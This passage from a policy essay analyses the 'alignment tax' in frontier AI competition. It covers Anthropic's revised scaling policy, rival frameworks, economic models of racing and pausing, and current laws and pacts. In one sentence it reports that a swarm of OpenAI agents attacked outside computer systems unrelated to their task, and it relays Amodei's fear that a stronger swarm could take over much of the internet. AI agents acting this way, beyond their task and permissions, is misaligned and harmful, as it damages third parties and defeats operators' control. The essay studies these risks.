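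The second promise could impose a far larger alignment tax, since Anthropic would delay for as long as it took to match its competitors. But those competitors would bear a similar tax, so Anthropic would lose little ground. The promise is weak because it applies only if all competitors near the frontier are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. Verification is also difficult. Two developers who made this promise could both be careful without falling behind if they could inspect each other's work, but if each waited for strong evidence of the other's care, both could stay careless without breaking their word.

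The third promise covers ordinary models as well and is the closest to a race to the top in Amodei's sense. Anthropic would spend roughly as much money and effort as its competitor had, without having to give up time. Williams and Freund welcome the promise and want other companies to copy it.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case where the argument from competition predicts that developers will neglect safety. However, in April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and it described the addition as mostly a clarification. If it justifies going ahead with a dangerous model largely by arguing that rivals' systems pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These requirements are procedural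 and set no minimum level of safety.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its default. Under the old policy, it started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker protections and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters even more when information is poor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Uncertainty about rivals therefore now favours weaker protections instead of stronger ones.

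### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, keeps the older arrangement. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

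OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a system, so it is narrower than the exception in Anthropic's second version, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. The third condition may not restrain much, though, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second can look like a small addition to the risk. The fourth is firmer because a company that honours it can lower its standard towards that of its least careful rival but must keep it higher than the rival's.

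The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented the company's protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is closer to Anthropic's present position than to OpenAI's, because rivals' conduct affects whether the company adopts a measure at all, not only whether it may later relax one.

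### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon a promise it was not going to keep, and to say so before the promise came due. He still holds that Anthropic broke its word and that people had relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom he quotes, accuses Anthropic and its staff of having used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation.

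People on LessWrong disagree about whether the old policy ever implied that Anthropic would pause alone. When a commenter complained that the conditions for pausing were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Hubinger later defended his reply by saying that he had described the conditions but had not claimed they would never change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers such commitments unwise because companies know too little to choose them well. He calls the old ones "implied" and regards their removal as the biggest change in version 3.0.

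Thomas takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the new policy is better and that the old approach distorted priorities. But he also thinks the first version and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He thinks this deserves criticism and counts himself among those at fault.

The critics have the better case on the wording. A company that promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind, and tells a government that it is acting unilaterally, has promised to pause unilaterally. The policy always allowed for revision, so there was good reason not to count on it years ahead, but that does not change what the company promised while the policy was in force.

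For competition between developers, the credibility of Anthropic's promises matters more than whether it deserves blame for changing one. Its promise to match careful competitors can encourage them only if they believe it, and they have now seen Anthropic rewrite a demanding promise before having to keep it. Mowshowitz concludes that readers should treat everything in the new policy as a statement of intent. He also objects to the substance, because a company that promises only to do as well as its rivals offers little comfort if they do badly.

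Williams and Freund began with a similar reaction but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think dropping the promise openly was better than pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and using its exit clause. However, they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, starting a race to the bottom as companies copy one another. They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, which would have imposed a small but certain alignment tax.

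In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. These could strengthen the race to the top by showing outsiders more. One goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result, which Williams and Freund call grading its own homework. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the trust asks for a review.

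### What restraint has cost

Anthropic did accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. The April announcement and the June release were only about two months apart, so he must have been counting from another date.

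Anthropic's alignment tax was the sales it gave up during the delay and the worse answers it gave some users afterwards. The second part resembles Gooen's proposal to concentrate the tax on dangerous tasks, because most requests still went to the stronger model. The delay may have lost Anthropic fewer sales than its length suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. That doesn't measure its lead over competitors, but a company loses fewer customers by waiting when its rivals can't yet offer the same thing.

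So the case is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay and a weaker product, but it is less informative about residual safety. A wave of break-ins carried out with Mythos would have been obvious to everyone and damaging to Anthropic, so the company had selfish as well as public-spirited reasons to be careful. Outsiders would be slower to notice if it skimped on checking for a rare and hidden form of misalignment.

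Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't tell what it would have earned otherwise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with some good choices made at substantial cost, but judges its safety culture to be strong compared with others and still inadequate.

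Anthropic's rapid growth does not show that safety work is good for business. Its customers may simply have wanted capable models, and its commercial success may have funded the safety work rather than resulted from it. Separating these explanations would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had equally good models and spent less on safety. Even if customers do pay for some of Anthropic's precautions, this shows only that those particular precautions help it compete.

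The same caution applies to a more recent delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to the release. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from its model-building teams. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

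The rise may have reflected investors' approval of the caution, but it could have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Amodei proposed new rules for the whole industry in the same essay. One morning's trading is also a poor measure of what a six-week delay will cost.

The delay counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. Amodei called it proactive and said that no incident had triggered it, so it looks like the discretionary kind of pause that Anthropic had said it would consider. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. Six weeks is a modest test of that, though transferring so many staff makes the sacrifice larger.

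Amodei's proposals also give a rough idea of how much larger an alignment tax Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

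## Agreements and laws that make every developer pay

Anthropic is willing to wait much longer if its rivals must wait too, which illustrates the case for a shared obligation. In the two-lab calculation, the tax hurt a lab's chances only when its rival did not bear it. A rule that binds every developer can therefore improve safety without changing who wins.

A tax on every developer leaves their chances of winning exactly the same only if it is proportional. Suppose one lab has 100 units of resources and its rival has 50, and each lab's chance of winning is proportional to what it has left after the tax. If both give up 20%, the weaker lab still wins a third of the time. If an audit takes 20 units from each, the weaker lab has 30 against 80, and its chance falls to 27%. Flat costs favour large companies, which is one reason lawmakers often exempt small developers.

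The obligation also has to cover every serious rival, since a single exempt developer can restart the race. Somebody must be able to check compliance, and the expected penalty for cheating must exceed the gain. If a cheater gains $G$ and inspectors catch it with probability $p$, the penalty $F$ must satisfy $pF > G$. If inspectors catch one cheater in four, the penalty must be more than four times the gain.

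Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made an early case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated the neglect of safety as a collective action problem and expected cooperation to be easier when developers trust one another, gain more from joint restraint, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less by cheating, and lose more if everyone cheats. Fines affect only some of these conditions, so a good agreement would also need inspections to build trust.

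### When rivals hold back without a law

When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled why. Two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every step raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. A firm wants to continue while the proportional gain in its future profits exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month of progress would raise those profits by 3% with its rival standing still, the firm will accept a 2% chance of disaster but not a 4% chance.

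If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk overtakes the gain. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If firms find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Mistrust can have the same effect, because stopping achieves little against a rival that might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm before it helps, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has this weakness.

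*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms instead keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. Racing together is more profitable only if the risk of disaster, averaged in a particular way, is below 10% a year.

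In the model, the firms race when risk is low and pace when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. An agreement could work without penalties in this middle range, because each firm wants to pace if the other does. At low risk, an agreement would need penalties. These thresholds account only for the firms' own lost profits, so the firms may still race at a level of risk the public would find intolerable.

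In the same paper, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can keep a new capability secret until it deploys it, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspectors who see only released products would miss this kind of cheating.

### How much a common rule could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, uses illustrative numbers to compare racing with a common rule. In its model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances of winning.

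Gan compares how large a monthly cut in danger would persuade labs to accept another month of delay. Labs under a common rule need only enough to cover the cost of waiting, $r$. A lab in a race needs

$$r + (N-1)r + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The second term arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and the third because a faster lab can take the prize from the others. With Gan's numbers, the three terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month. A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the labs would demand together.

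| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab almost stops and the other two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, but must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule delays everyone by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

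The last arrangement lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. It is close to a ban on capability research, so the 12-month limit is a better guide to what a government might try. One lab in three acting alone achieves 27% of the benefit of the full common rule, which is a reasonable share, although Gan stresses how little it is. Under the third arrangement, the labs respond to compulsory safety work by racing harder, which is a form of risk compensation. The model exaggerates this effect because its labs earn nothing from serving customers, so they put all their remaining computing power into research, which no real company would do.

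The share of the excess danger that comes from the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize's reward for speed first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65% when the danger at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

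These figures are a less reliable guide to real labs than their precision suggests. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. The model therefore attributes to the head start all the speed that its other two terms can't explain. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk were below about 12%, no value of a head start would produce the assumed race, so the model is most useful to people who already think the danger is high. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%, though they don't assume a fast takeoff.

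### What the current rules demand

A law can require developers to disclose how they are addressing a danger or to keep the danger low. Disclosure takes staff time and causes some embarrassment. A requirement to keep the danger low can delay a product for months, so it is potentially a much larger alignment tax. The main American state laws mostly require disclosure.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | Main duties | Largest penalty |
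|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
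| EU rules for general-purpose AI, which began to apply in August 2025 | Every provider of such models, with heavier duties for the most powerful | Document the model; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

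SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure because a company must follow the framework it publishes. But the company writes the framework, and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons. New York's legislature passed a bill that also banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban. EU law comes closest to requiring safety, since providers of the most powerful models must reduce the risks they find, but it sets no numerical limit on risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws are not enough.

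The Accord is a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it on 29 September. External auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

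Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because the labs choose their speed and the Accord doesn't limit it. The Accord's auditors are more promising. If they could tell rivals and governments what a company had built in secret, they would provide the transparency that is necessary for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and an audit can't reassure competitors if only the company's own board reads it.

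### Amodei's plan for the industry

Amodei (2026) presented his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* two weeks before the Accord. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

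Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it. The order fits the economic models, since inspectors can make a later speed limit believable. In his November sequel, Amodei asked for legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

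Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Altman had already said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The objection has some force, because a tax that leaves relative positions unchanged keeps the leader in front. It supports having governments write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong.

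Companies may also need legal protection from governments, because competitors who jointly agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. According to an article in Lawfare, this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Without legal protection, the companies most willing to slow down together may be afraid to discuss it.

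### Would a national tax hand the lead to another country?

The main objection to a national law is that it moves the race from companies to countries. An American law binds OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese rivals, and there is no world government that can bind them all. If small leads matter a lot, even a small tax is dangerous, as in the two-lab calculation. The country that falls behind might lose military security and political freedom as well as profits. A less careful country could also cause the catastrophe that the tax was supposed to prevent, leaving the careful one with neither safety nor the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

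The estimated costs of rules like those now in force are too small to support this objection. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would cost about 1% as much as training a leading model, and that America has about a tenfold advantage in computing power. A 1% cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.9-fold. Even if the rules cost five times as much, the advantage would still be 9.5-fold, and decisions about exporting chips would matter far more.

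Alexander's estimate does not cover the delays a speed limit would cause. With the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, a company that trained two generations of models a year could lose four to six months of that year. If the American lead is also a matter of months, a year of these delays might erase it, provided China kept its own pace.

An American slowdown might not give China a lasting advantage. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. *America First* questions whether China would overtake the US, because only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, a delay at the frontier delays everyone, and the alignment tax falls less on the US alone than it appears to. This is plausible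 for a short delay, but a long one would give China time to develop its own methods. The argument therefore supports a limited slowdown, with regular checks on the American lead, better than an open-ended pause.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state doesn't gain by racing, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves too little time for safety research to work. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and think that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much less risk. Their argument is strong against racing whatever the risks, but weaker against a government that is willing to slow down with China and afraid to do so alone. Such a government can accept the whole argument and still want proof that China is slowing too.

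That proof does not yet exist. An open letter of July 2026, signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, asked the US government to support developing tools that could verify a slowdown and, as Fortune (2026) put it, "hold every company to the same rules at the same time". Before a US-China dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, but conceded that nobody should expect a treaty. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but cannot reveal a secret training run.

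Even a rule that covered every developer could do more harm than it prevented. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2019) modelled a race between safe and unsafe development and found that self-interest conflicts with the common good only under certain combinations of risk and timing. Under other combinations, regulation may not help, and in some long races encouraging risk-taking would be better. In the race experiment, a law enforcing Safe at the lowest level of risk would have made both players slightly worse off. But only the players bore the danger. If a disaster would also hurt millions of other people, a rule is justified at a much lower level of risk.

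Timing matters for AI too. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on what researchers learn in that time. In Gan's model, if they learned nothing, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely, because the world would live with dangerous systems for longer.
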